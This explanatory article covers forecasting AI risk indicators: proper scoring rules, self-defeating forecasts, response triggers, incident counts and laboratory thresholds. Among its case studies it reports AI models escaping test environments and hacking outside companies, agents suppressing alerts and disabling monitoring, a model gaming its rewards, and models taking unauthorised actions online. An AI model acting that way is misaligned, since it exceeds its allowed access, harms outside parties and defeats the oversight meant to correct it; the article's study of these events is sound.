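# Forecasting AI risk indicators that policymakers will react to

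## What makes a forecast of an AI warning sign different from a weather forecast?

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an AI warning sign can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Forecasters put probabilities on measurable signs of danger, such as how many AI incidents a public database will record next year or whether a new model will pass a test of its ability to hack computer networks. Governments and AI laboratories want these forecasts early so that they can act before the harm occurs. If they do act, the harm may come later, be smaller, or not happen at all, and the forecast then looks wrong.

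A *risk indicator* is a measurable sign of AI danger, such as an incident count, a loss figure or a capability test result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes bringing AI developers' risk management closer to that of older industries, separates internal indicators, mainly what a model can do, from external ones, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. It recommends that developers give each indicator a threshold precise enough to trigger protective measures. This is one kind of *response rule*, the way a government or laboratory turns the level of an indicator, or a forecast of it, into action. Most response rules are much less precise, such as a minister calling a meeting after reading a bad headline.

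### Questions, markets and scores

Forecasters state probabilities as numbers because verbal descriptions are too ambiguous. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported a panel at which Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A numerical forecast also needs a question whose answer can be checked. For example, in *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open to predict how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, would report for February through May 2026. The total for the same months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. At one point, the users collectively gave a 72.5% probability to a total from 105 to 134.

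The *resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide how a question is settled. Roche's specify even which filter to select on the OECD's chart. Looser criteria cause arguments about what counts. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares predictions from two forecasting sites, recalled in a comment that the sudden popularity of the Chinese model DeepSeek had moved the technology sector by something like a trillion dollars. Two of the questions in the comparison had no wording to exclude this as an AI disaster, though their writers presumably meant harm that an AI system causes more directly.

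In a *forecasting tournament*, many people answer a set of questions on one theme and compete on accuracy. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, often runs them with a nonprofit or government agency that wants to use the answers in its own decisions, and pays cash prizes. In a *prediction market*, people trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. If the price is 0.25, anyone who thinks the chance is above 25% has a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. *Will there be an AI loss of control*, a market on the site Manifold, at one point showed a 25% chance of a documented incident in 2026 in which an AI system out of its developers' control directly causes more than $100 million in damage.

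Tournament organisers also need a way to score forecasters, and the most obvious rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes this rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six would score higher on average by saying 5% (0.80 against 0.72). A *proper scoring rule* rewards stating one's true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

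The best-known proper rule came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop meteorologists from "playing the system", that is, from studying the scoring method harder than the sky. In its common modern form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that an AI agent will break into an outside company's network during a safety test this quarter:

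| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shading the number in either direction costs something. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first part depends on *q*, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*. (Brier's original score added the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. On that scale a set of ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, where repeating "30%" ten times would have scored 0.42.)

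The algebra takes for granted that *p* stays where it is while the forecaster chooses *q*. For rain it does.

### Four links between a forecast and the response

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because an authoritative published forecast changes the economic activity it describes. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument, which rests on a distinction between natural and social events. They give traffic as a modern example, since drivers switch to a road that a navigation service predicts will be clear, and fill it. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is a *reflexive forecast*, which machine-learning researchers call "performative". AI indicators, even the technical-looking ones, are social in Morgenstern's sense, because a model's score on a test depends partly on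 what its developer decided to train it to do.

A published forecast can prompt a policy response that changes the outcome it predicts. People usually have this effect in mind, though policy also affects forecasts in other ways. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI-written malware will shut down a hospital network this winter. The health ministry has promised emergency security work if her published forecast reaches 20%, and that work would cut the chance to 2%. The chance therefore falls to 2% if she announces 20% or more, and stays at 30% if she announces anything lower. No forecast she can publish is a *fixed point*, meaning a forecast that equals the probability that results once people have reacted to it. Her Brier score also no longer rewards her for reporting what she believes. She gets the best score on average by announcing exactly 20%, which is just enough to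 trigger the security work, although she never believes the chance is 20%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. In their toy simulations, the gap was often more than 5 to 10%. Chan (2022) notes in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world with their predictions.

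People can react to an indicator even if forecasters keep their predictions private. For example, an analyst at an insurance company might count six break-ins a month by AI agents during safety tests from January to March, and write "72 this year" in a private notebook. If a regulator looking at the same monthly figures orders laboratories in April to run such tests offline, the year might end with 25 break-ins, even though nobody else saw the forecast.

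Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit two economists of the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, with the distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter events. The analyst's notebook is private in this sense. Nothing in it influences the regulator, so the Brier score still rewards an honest forecast. But even a private forecast has to account for what the regulator will do. To arrive at 25, the analyst had to estimate how high the count must go before the regulator acts, how quickly the order would follow and whether laboratories would comply. Past data are a poor guide here because they come from months when the count was too low to alarm anyone. And if laboratories and governments adopt thresholds like those *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends, and the thresholds work, high readings will tend not to last, so extending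 the trend line will fail most often where the trend looks worst.

Officials can also misread a forecast that takes their own response into account. If the analyst had foreseen the order and written 25, the figure would have been low because the analyst expected the order. An official who took it to mean that the danger was low, and so cancelled the order, would have made the right figure closer to 72.

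A response can also change how people measure the indicator. Suppose a government reacts to several AI misdiagnoses by making hospitals report every AI error, and errors fall by a third while reports double. A forecaster who predicted a lower count because she expected the law to work would be right that errors fell but wrong about the count. Existing counts are also affected by changes in reporting. Our World in Data (2026) defines one widely used annual series, from the AI Incident Database, as the number of "reported incidents where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm", so it can rise when reporting increases even if harm does not. The rise from 59 to 103 in the OECD's healthcare figures could reflect more harm, more use of AI in hospitals or more attention to it, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

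The last link is a conflict of interest, where someone who can affect the outcome or its resolution has a stake in it. For example, a laboratory manager might bet that no model will cross the company's threshold for biological risk before the end of the year, then move a test of a model close to that threshold from December to January. Tournament organisers guard against part of this. Metaculus (2025) bars its own employees, those of its partners, and their families and households from its competitions, and keeps the final say on how questions resolve. These rules cover people close to the writing and settling of questions, but not the staff of a laboratory or ministry whose conduct decides the event, unless their employer is a partner.

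Experts can have a stake in a forecast without betting on it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who care what decision the reader of their forecast will make, and so have a reason to skew it. A researcher who wants a moratorium on some kind of model and a company that fears one are both in this position, and both may know more about the risk than anyone neutral. The paper proposes scoring rules designed to offset this interest.

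A reflexive forecast is *self-defeating* if it makes itself false, as when a warning about hospital malware leads hospitals to fund the defences that stop it. It is *self-fulfilling* if it makes itself true. For example, if a respected group predicts that some laboratory will release a model with dangerous cyber abilities by summer, rival laboratories may cut short their own safety testing to avoid coming second, and one of them then releases such a model in June. Optimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves, if they persuade people to stop taking precautions. Many forecasts have no noticeable effect on what they predict. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score even when bookmakers favour Liverpool. The essay argues that disasters are different because forecasts of them strongly influence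 the people who can prevent them.

### Warnings and bets

When a response is possible, the question "how likely is this?" has at least two good answers. A *current-policy forecast* assumes no action beyond the policies already in force. An *all-things-considered forecast* includes the responses the forecaster expects.

Two hypothetical analysts, Ana and Ben, agree about the technology but report different forecasts. Both think that under present rules there is a 40% chance that an AI-run cyberattack will do more than a billion dollars of damage within two years, and that mandatory security standards would cut that chance to 10%. Ana reports 40%. Ben thinks it 80% likely that governments will impose the standards in time, so he reports 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, which is 16%. Anyone who sees only the two forecasts will think Ben is more optimistic about AI, but his number is lower because he is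 optimistic about governments.

An insurer setting aside reserves needs Ben's figure of 16%. That figure would mislead a minister deciding whether to impose the standards, because it already reflects an expectation that the minister will impose them. The minister needs to compare the 40% and the 10%, which are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities of an outcome given that some other event, such as a new law, occurs.

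Ana has made no mistake as long as she says what her number assumes, but she would be making one if she offered to bet at 40%. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, named this error *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avoid a bad outcome, as though they would sleepwalk into it. Schubert's examples include Marx on the ruling classes, predictions that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out who will try to break it. The other is that speakers switch between predictions, meaning what they would bet on, and warnings, meaning what will happen unless somebody acts. They may have a motive for doing so, because a flat prediction of disaster frightens people more than "disaster, if we do nothing", which is easy to dismiss when everyone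 knows that some action will follow.

Some of the spread in published estimates of AI risk probably comes from this, though *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* offers that explanation as a guess and does not measure the effect. In an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI this century at 10%. He multiplied a 50% chance of building something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance of failing to stay in charge afterwards. Ord's book, *The Precipice*, explains that its estimates already allow for a serious effort to reduce the risks and would be substantially higher under business as usual, so the 10% is not an estimate of the danger society faces if it does nothing.

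Nobody has shown how common sleepwalk bias is. Schubert's examples are cases where people did act, and commenters on the post offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. One pointed out that settling the question would take a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. For AI, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) argued that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed society would not respond, and cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that it would. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An all-things-considered forecast has to allow for governments withdrawing responses as well as making new ones.

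Schubert accepted that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. He thought this likelier when the disaster comes too fast for people to react, when those who could act cannot easily see it coming, when it is not salient enough to override more immediate concerns, when conflict or free-riding gets in the way, or when the technical problem turns out harder than it looked. He listed artificial general intelligence as "possibly" a danger that may be hard to observe in time. Ord added in the same interview that the evidence may never be clear enough to deter every developer. The risk could fall as it became more obvious, since nobody would switch on a system that was sure to go wrong. But if estimates of the risk range from 2% to 50%, the developers who go ahead will be the ones who believe the 2%.

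## Which AI indicators make governments and laboratories act?

In 2025 and 2026, governments and laboratories reacted most visibly to single serious incidents, usually ones that an AI company had disclosed about itself. Rising incident counts had little visible effect on their own. A few triggers work automatically, but most let someone decide not to act, so a forecaster has to predict that decision as well as the indicator.

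| Indicator | Who measures it | Who acts on it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly incident counts | Editors of public databases, the OECD | No one in particular | Discretionary |
| A single serious incident | The company involved, its victims, outside testers | The company, its rivals, regulators, state attorneys general, the White House | Discretionary |
| Capability tests | The laboratory, sometimes with outside evaluators | The laboratory | Written in advance, but the laboratory judges the result |
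| Training compute | The developer | The developer and the European Commission | Largely automatic |
| Alerts about a running model | The laboratory's monitoring software | The same software, then staff | Automatic at first |

### Who watches which number

Editors at the AI Incident Database gather reports and group those about the same event into one incident. They have 233 incidents for 2024. The OECD's monitor uses news coverage. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm, and adds none of its own. No major AI law triggers any action when one of these totals reaches a set level. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, comes closest to giving incident data an official use. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with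 the EU's AI Act, and it lists incident databases among the sources they can consult when analysing a risk.

A regulator would learn more from a count of severe incidents than from a raw total, but severity is hard to label. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eight language models then tried to match the labels the experts had settled on after discussion, and four of them did worse than chance on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents is a small sample, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the experts' level of agreement after the researchers clarified its instructions. MIT now plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model. The number of severe incidents in 2025 could therefore change without any new incidents,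 so a forecasting question about it should specify the version of the tracker.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". This threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). It is one of the most automatic triggers in AI law, because the developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties without any official first finding the model dangerous. But developers can predict months ahead that a model will cross the threshold and keep it below, and governments can change or drop the threshold. For example, the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order ended when the order was revoked.

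Laboratories also set *capability thresholds*. They name an ability in advance, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and the protections they will put in place once a model has it. These written rules can still leave the company a decision to make. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied its stricter protections because it could not rule that out.

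Developers who sign the EU code have to forecast as well. They define tiers for a systemic risk, such as a model's usefulness for cyberattacks, and describe the protections each tier would require. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. Developers must state its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the whole framework within five business days after it is confirmed. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of an EU compliance newsletter, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

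The fastest triggers are in the laboratories' own software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the activity if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's equivalent blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These tools stop a particular task, and people decide what happens next.

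They also depend on reliable monitoring. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cited the company's own report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Staff can also dismiss valid alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept the tasks in use for too long.

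### From sign to action

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, was among the first to react. Two days after the disclosure, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began a review of past ones that eventually covered 141,006 runs. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). For several weeks it also paused the riskier part of the training in which models practise tasks for reward. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic described the pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

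Officials took longer to respond. By late August, fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They told the company to preserve its records and to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

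California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

The quickest official response followed an incident that seems to have done little damage. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the announcement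 left penalties and enforcement unclear. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, also traced the task force's first action to the visa applications. The government may have responded quickly because it was the target, though one case is not enough to establish that.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October.

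| Sign | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity evaluations, 23 July | 2 days |
| The same | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI, by 24 August | At most 34 days |
| The same, and later incidents | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 October | 85 days |
| The same, and later incidents | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives, 26 October | 97 days |
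| The Hugging Face disclosure | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | 118 days |
| Anthropic tells the State Department about the visa applications, 8 October | The White House task force makes reporting mandatory, 9 October | 1 day |
| Anthropic discovers its models' actions on real websites, late September | Anthropic reports suspending live internet access, 9 October | About two weeks |

The delays depend on which event they are measured from. The White House acted one day after the State Department heard about the visa applications, but about five months after the first application. The delays also depend on which action counts as a response. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had begun its inquiry over the summer, so a question about when the agency would open an inquiry would have resolved earlier than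 one about when it would send subpoenas.

Some responses would have happened even without the indicator. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Office of the Attorney General described the case as the first of its kind by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. At least eight states were suing over the chatbot by November, so another state suit was fairly likely even if no model had hacked anything. But California's suit does look like a response to the hack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state began investigating after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable".

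This table includes only signs that somebody acted on, so it can't show how likely a sign is to prompt a response. Rules can also be delayed while warnings accumulate. On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, an EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay was not a reaction to the break-in, since lawmakers had been working on it since the previous autumn and the duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring rather than the testing of frontier models. But recorded incidents had been rising for years when the duties were postponed.

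Some responses happen before the public has seen any sign of a problem. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It described both steps in its August post, months later. An outsider forecasting Anthropic's incidents that spring would not have known about much of what the company was doing to prevent them.

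### A projected 6- to 11-fold rise

A statistical model published in January 2026 projects that the yearly number of recorded AI incidents will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, which is growth of roughly 43% to 62% a year over five years. The model uses data from the AI Incident Database from the 1990s to 2025, with MIT's labels for the type of risk. Reports of recent events arrive late, so the researchers scaled up the partial count for the newest year according to the usual monthly pattern.

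They fitted the yearly totals with Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events that occur independently of one another. In outline, the model is:

log(expected incidents in year *t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

The expected count of recorded incidents grows by a constant factor each year, e^*b* until 2021 and e^(*b* + *c*) afterwards. The model includes *c* because recorded incidents started rising much faster around 2021. Recent years also get extra weight, so the projection depends heavily on the period of fast growth. A second regression divides the total among types of risk and shows the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and system safety failures. Many simulations with slightly different assumptions give a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten, if the future resembles the past.

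To test the method for 2022, 2023 and 2024, they fitted the model only to earlier years and compared its forecasts with what the database later recorded. They also compared it with a simple baseline that extends the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. These results are thin support for a projection to 2030. They also used the errors from this test to tune the model's uncertainty ranges, so the test is not an independent check on those ranges.

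The builders say they leave out future policy, including the effects of the EU's AI Act, and assume growth never levels off. Their forecast is therefore close to a projection under current policy, and is better suited to planning how many investigators to hire than to predicting what will happen in 2030. Their assumption that incidents are independent also looks weak after July 2026. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and within three days the number of known break-ins by AI models had risen by three. When one disclosure leads to others like this, counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts.

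### When the count rises and the harm falls

The effect of reporting on an incident count can be put as a simple product:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected and reported

Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents occur in a country in one year and that an incident database records 20% of them, or 200. The government then passes a law that sets safety standards and requires incidents to be reported. The standards cut the true number of incidents to 700, and the reporting duty raises the recorded share to 50%, so the database now records 350. The count has risen by 75% even though the law has cut incidents by 30%, and a minister who watches only the count may conclude that the law has failed. The count would have fallen only if the recorded share had stayed below about 29%, which would mean that the reporting duty had barely worked.

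The recorded share can be very low even for serious events. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July dated from April, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. For those months the public count of such break-ins by Claude was zero, because nobody had looked. Anthropic later searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* put the total at four. The count rose because Anthropic looked harder, so the increase doesn't show whether Claude had become more dangerous since July.

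The White House's October order is likely to push the recorded share up. If companies obey it, they will report incidents they would once have kept to themselves, and any forecast of the 2027 count has to allow for that. The size of the increase is hard to guess because the order states no penalties. The figures also depend on individual contributors. According to the builders of the January model, one person compiles half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so the count could dip if that person took a long break.

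Policy can also lower the share of incidents that companies report. A company that sees a rival disclose a break-in and then get sued for it has a reason to disclose less. The EU code tries to counter this by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If companies did report less, the count could fall while harm rose, and a regulator who took the lower count to mean less harm would be making a worse mistake than the one in the example.

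One partial remedy is to publish how much was searched. Anthropic's first review found six runs involving break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later review could be compared with that rate, but only if it covered similar runs. The second search was about 3,400 times larger and found only one more incident, presumably because most of the added transcripts came from work with little chance of a break-in. Another remedy is to count only harms too large to hide, such as deaths or very large losses. Reporting laws should change those figures less, but such events are so rare that one bad month can double the total. The January model's builders concluded that incident data alone can hardly show a policy's effect.

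### When a laboratory sets its own threshold

A laboratory decides what counts as reaching a capability threshold, when to run the tests, how to interpret the results, and whether to change the threshold afterwards. Anyone forecasting "Will this company's next model reach its high-risk tier by December?" is therefore partly forecasting the company's choices, and better reporting of how the model performed would not change that.

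Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will be capable enough to cross the threshold as currently written. Crossing it would commit the laboratory to months of security work before release. If the model is that capable, the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the laboratory will redefine the tier or put off the decisive test until January. The chance that it announces a crossing by December is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. An official who reads the 60% as the chance that the model has the dangerous ability will underestimate that chance, which is still 80%. Officials can also overestimate a model's ability from a laboratory's actions, as might have happened with Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic put its protections in place before it knew whether the model needed them.

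Laboratories sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. Tests go out of date, and an incident can reveal a danger that the old tiers missed. The EU code provides for revisions and calls for a fresh assessment of the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. But commercial pressure can also influence revisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forecast about OpenAI's safeguards therefore has to cover its competitors' behaviour too.

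The timelines that developers send to the AI Office have the same weakness. A developer that predicts it will reach the next tier in 2028 can make the prediction more likely to come true by training a less capable model or by redefining the tier. The code requires a changelog with the date of each revision and the reasons for it, so the AI Office can at least tell when a definition has changed. Question writers can get some of the same protection by tying a forecasting question to a dated version of the laboratory's framework. A test run by an outside body, with a pass mark that the laboratory cannot change, would be better still. Outside testing already produces indicators that laboratories do not control. On 4 August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

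## Can a forecast be right, or useful, when policymakers act on it?

A published forecast of an AI incident can be correct even when officials act on it, if their response grows gradually with the forecast. If they act only once the forecast reaches a fixed level, there may be no correct number to publish. Even a correct forecast can be of little use to them, because it reflects both the danger and their expected reaction to it.

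### When a correct forecast exists

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern's objection to economic forecasting. They argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction to a forecast by publishing a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people react to it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a major AI incident this year if regulators do nothing, and a 20% chance if they use all their powers. Suppose also that they respond in proportion to the published probability *p*, so that a forecast of 10% leads them to take a tenth of the possible measures and a forecast of 50% leads them to take half. The chance of an incident after publication is then

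*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the response cuts the chance to 36%. A forecast of 36% would also be wrong, because the weaker response leaves the chance at about 46%. The forecast is right when *p* equals *R*(*p*), which gives 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 43%. Regulators who read 43% take 43% of the measures, which lowers the chance from 60% to 43%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing of a square to explain why such a number exists. The horizontal axis is the published probability, the vertical axis is the probability that results, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The response is a line from the left edge to the right edge. Anyone who draws that line without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal, and each point where the line touches it is a correct forecast.

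The argument needs three assumptions. The quantity must have a lower and an upper limit, as probabilities always do. The response must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. And every possible forecast must produce a definite response that the forecaster can know. Grunberg and Modigliani thought these conditions normally hold. They reasoned that anyone who can privately predict people's behaviour must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out how they would react to a published forecast.

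A forecaster who doesn't know exactly how policymakers will respond might still reach the fixed point by publishing a forecast, watching the outcome and revising. In the example, the successive forecasts would be 60%, 36%, 46%, 42% and 43%, with each error 40% as large as the one before. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have altered. The method works if the outcome moves by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. It also assumes that people respond only to the latest figure, which is doubtful for governments, because regulators who hired inspectors after a forecast of 60% would probably not dismiss most of them after a forecast of 36%.

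Several different forecasts can also be correct, depending on which one is published. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run. Savers are more likely to withdraw their money if they read that a run is likely. In the paper's formula, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that if the newspaper publishes any of these numbers, it becomes the actual chance of a run. In a race between AI laboratories, either a low or a high forecast of rushed releases might similarly come true if published. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to choose the less harmful one.

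### Triggers, inventions and sabotage

Now suppose that the regulators do nothing until the published probability reaches 50%, and then use all their powers.

| Published probability | Resulting chance, proportional response | Resulting chance, trigger at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 49% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% | 20% |

With the trigger, no published number is correct, just as none was in the example of the health ministry and the hospital malware. The continuity assumption fails because the outcome jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Revising the forecast doesn't help, because the forecaster would alternate between 60% and 20% forever.

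Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that jumps like this are common enough that the 1954 result applies much less widely than its authors claimed. He calls a reaction *weak* if it is predictable and nobody is trying to make the forecast fail, and says that even a weak reaction can make every possible forecast wrong. One of his examples is a shop that charges $39.99 because many customers balk at $40. Officials may well react differently to 49% and 50% in the same way. Another of his examples is an election with ten voters, in which a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so a forecast of 62.4% can't come true. Newspapers also round their figures, so the public can't respond to every decimal place.

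The price example is more serious for AI forecasts than the other two. An incident either happens or doesn't, but its probability can take any value. Rounding 42.9% to 43% makes the forecast wrong by only a tenth of a point, while a trigger at 50% makes every available forecast wrong by at least ten points.

Uncertainty about the trigger can restore a fixed point. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the regulators will act at some level between 40% and 60%, with every level in that range equally likely. A forecast of 45% then has a one-in-four chance of making them act, and a forecast of 55% has a three-in-four chance. The overall chance of an incident falls smoothly as the forecast rises, and it equals the forecast at about 47%. At that forecast, the regulators have a one-in-three chance of acting, so the chance of an incident is a third of 20% plus two thirds of 60%, or about 47%. Oesterheld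 and colleagues note that a forecaster can average over any unknown factor that affects the response in this way.

The 47% forecast correctly states what the forecaster believes, and across many similar cases about 47% would end in an incident. In any one case, the chance is 20% if regulators act and 60% if they don't. If a government announced exactly which forecast would make it act, it would remove the uncertainty about its response and the fixed point that depends on it. This problem arises only when the threshold applies to the forecast itself. A threshold for a model's test score doesn't cause it unless publishing the forecast changes the score.

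Harel calls a reaction *strong* if nobody can predict it because it is creative. He imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents one that can. Harel concludes that a correct forecast is impossible in such cases, though he accepts that people can surprise forecasters without having read any forecast. His argument covers predictions that are either true or false. A forecaster who states probabilities can allow for an invention that nobody has described, as AI forecasters already must when they ask whether someone will find a way to contain a dangerous model. Their estimate may be poor, but a reasonable one is still possible when the reaction is creative.

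A reaction is *vicious* if its purpose is to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to matching coins when one player has to show a coin first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms facing a price cap may deliberately create shortages to discredit the officials who said supply would be adequate. He offers this as a possible explanation of shortages that often follow price controls, but admits it would be hard to verify because the firms would hide what they were doing.

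An AI laboratory could do the same to a forecaster it disliked, by timing a capability test so that the forecast looked wrong. Only a forecast of 50% is safe from this, and it contains no information. The risk is real for questions that one company settles by its own choice, but much smaller for questions about deaths or financial losses, which nobody is likely to cause just to embarrass a forecaster.

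### Correct on average and still unhelpful

Forecasters can avoid the problem of triggers if they settle for *calibration*, which means that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibration is always achievable, even when the response jumps. His method learns from past forecasts and their outcomes, then picks at random among the forecasting rules it has tried, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the response.

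The random choice gets round the trigger. In the running example, a forecaster could publish 49.9% three times out of four and 50% the fourth time. Regulators would stay idle in three quarters of the cases, with a 60% chance of an incident, and act in the remaining quarter, with a 20% chance. Incidents would happen in 50% of cases overall. Rounded to the nearest whole number, every forecast would be 50%, exactly matching that rate. But the regulators' decision to act would depend on the forecaster's random choice, and the real chance of an incident would not be 50% in any single case.

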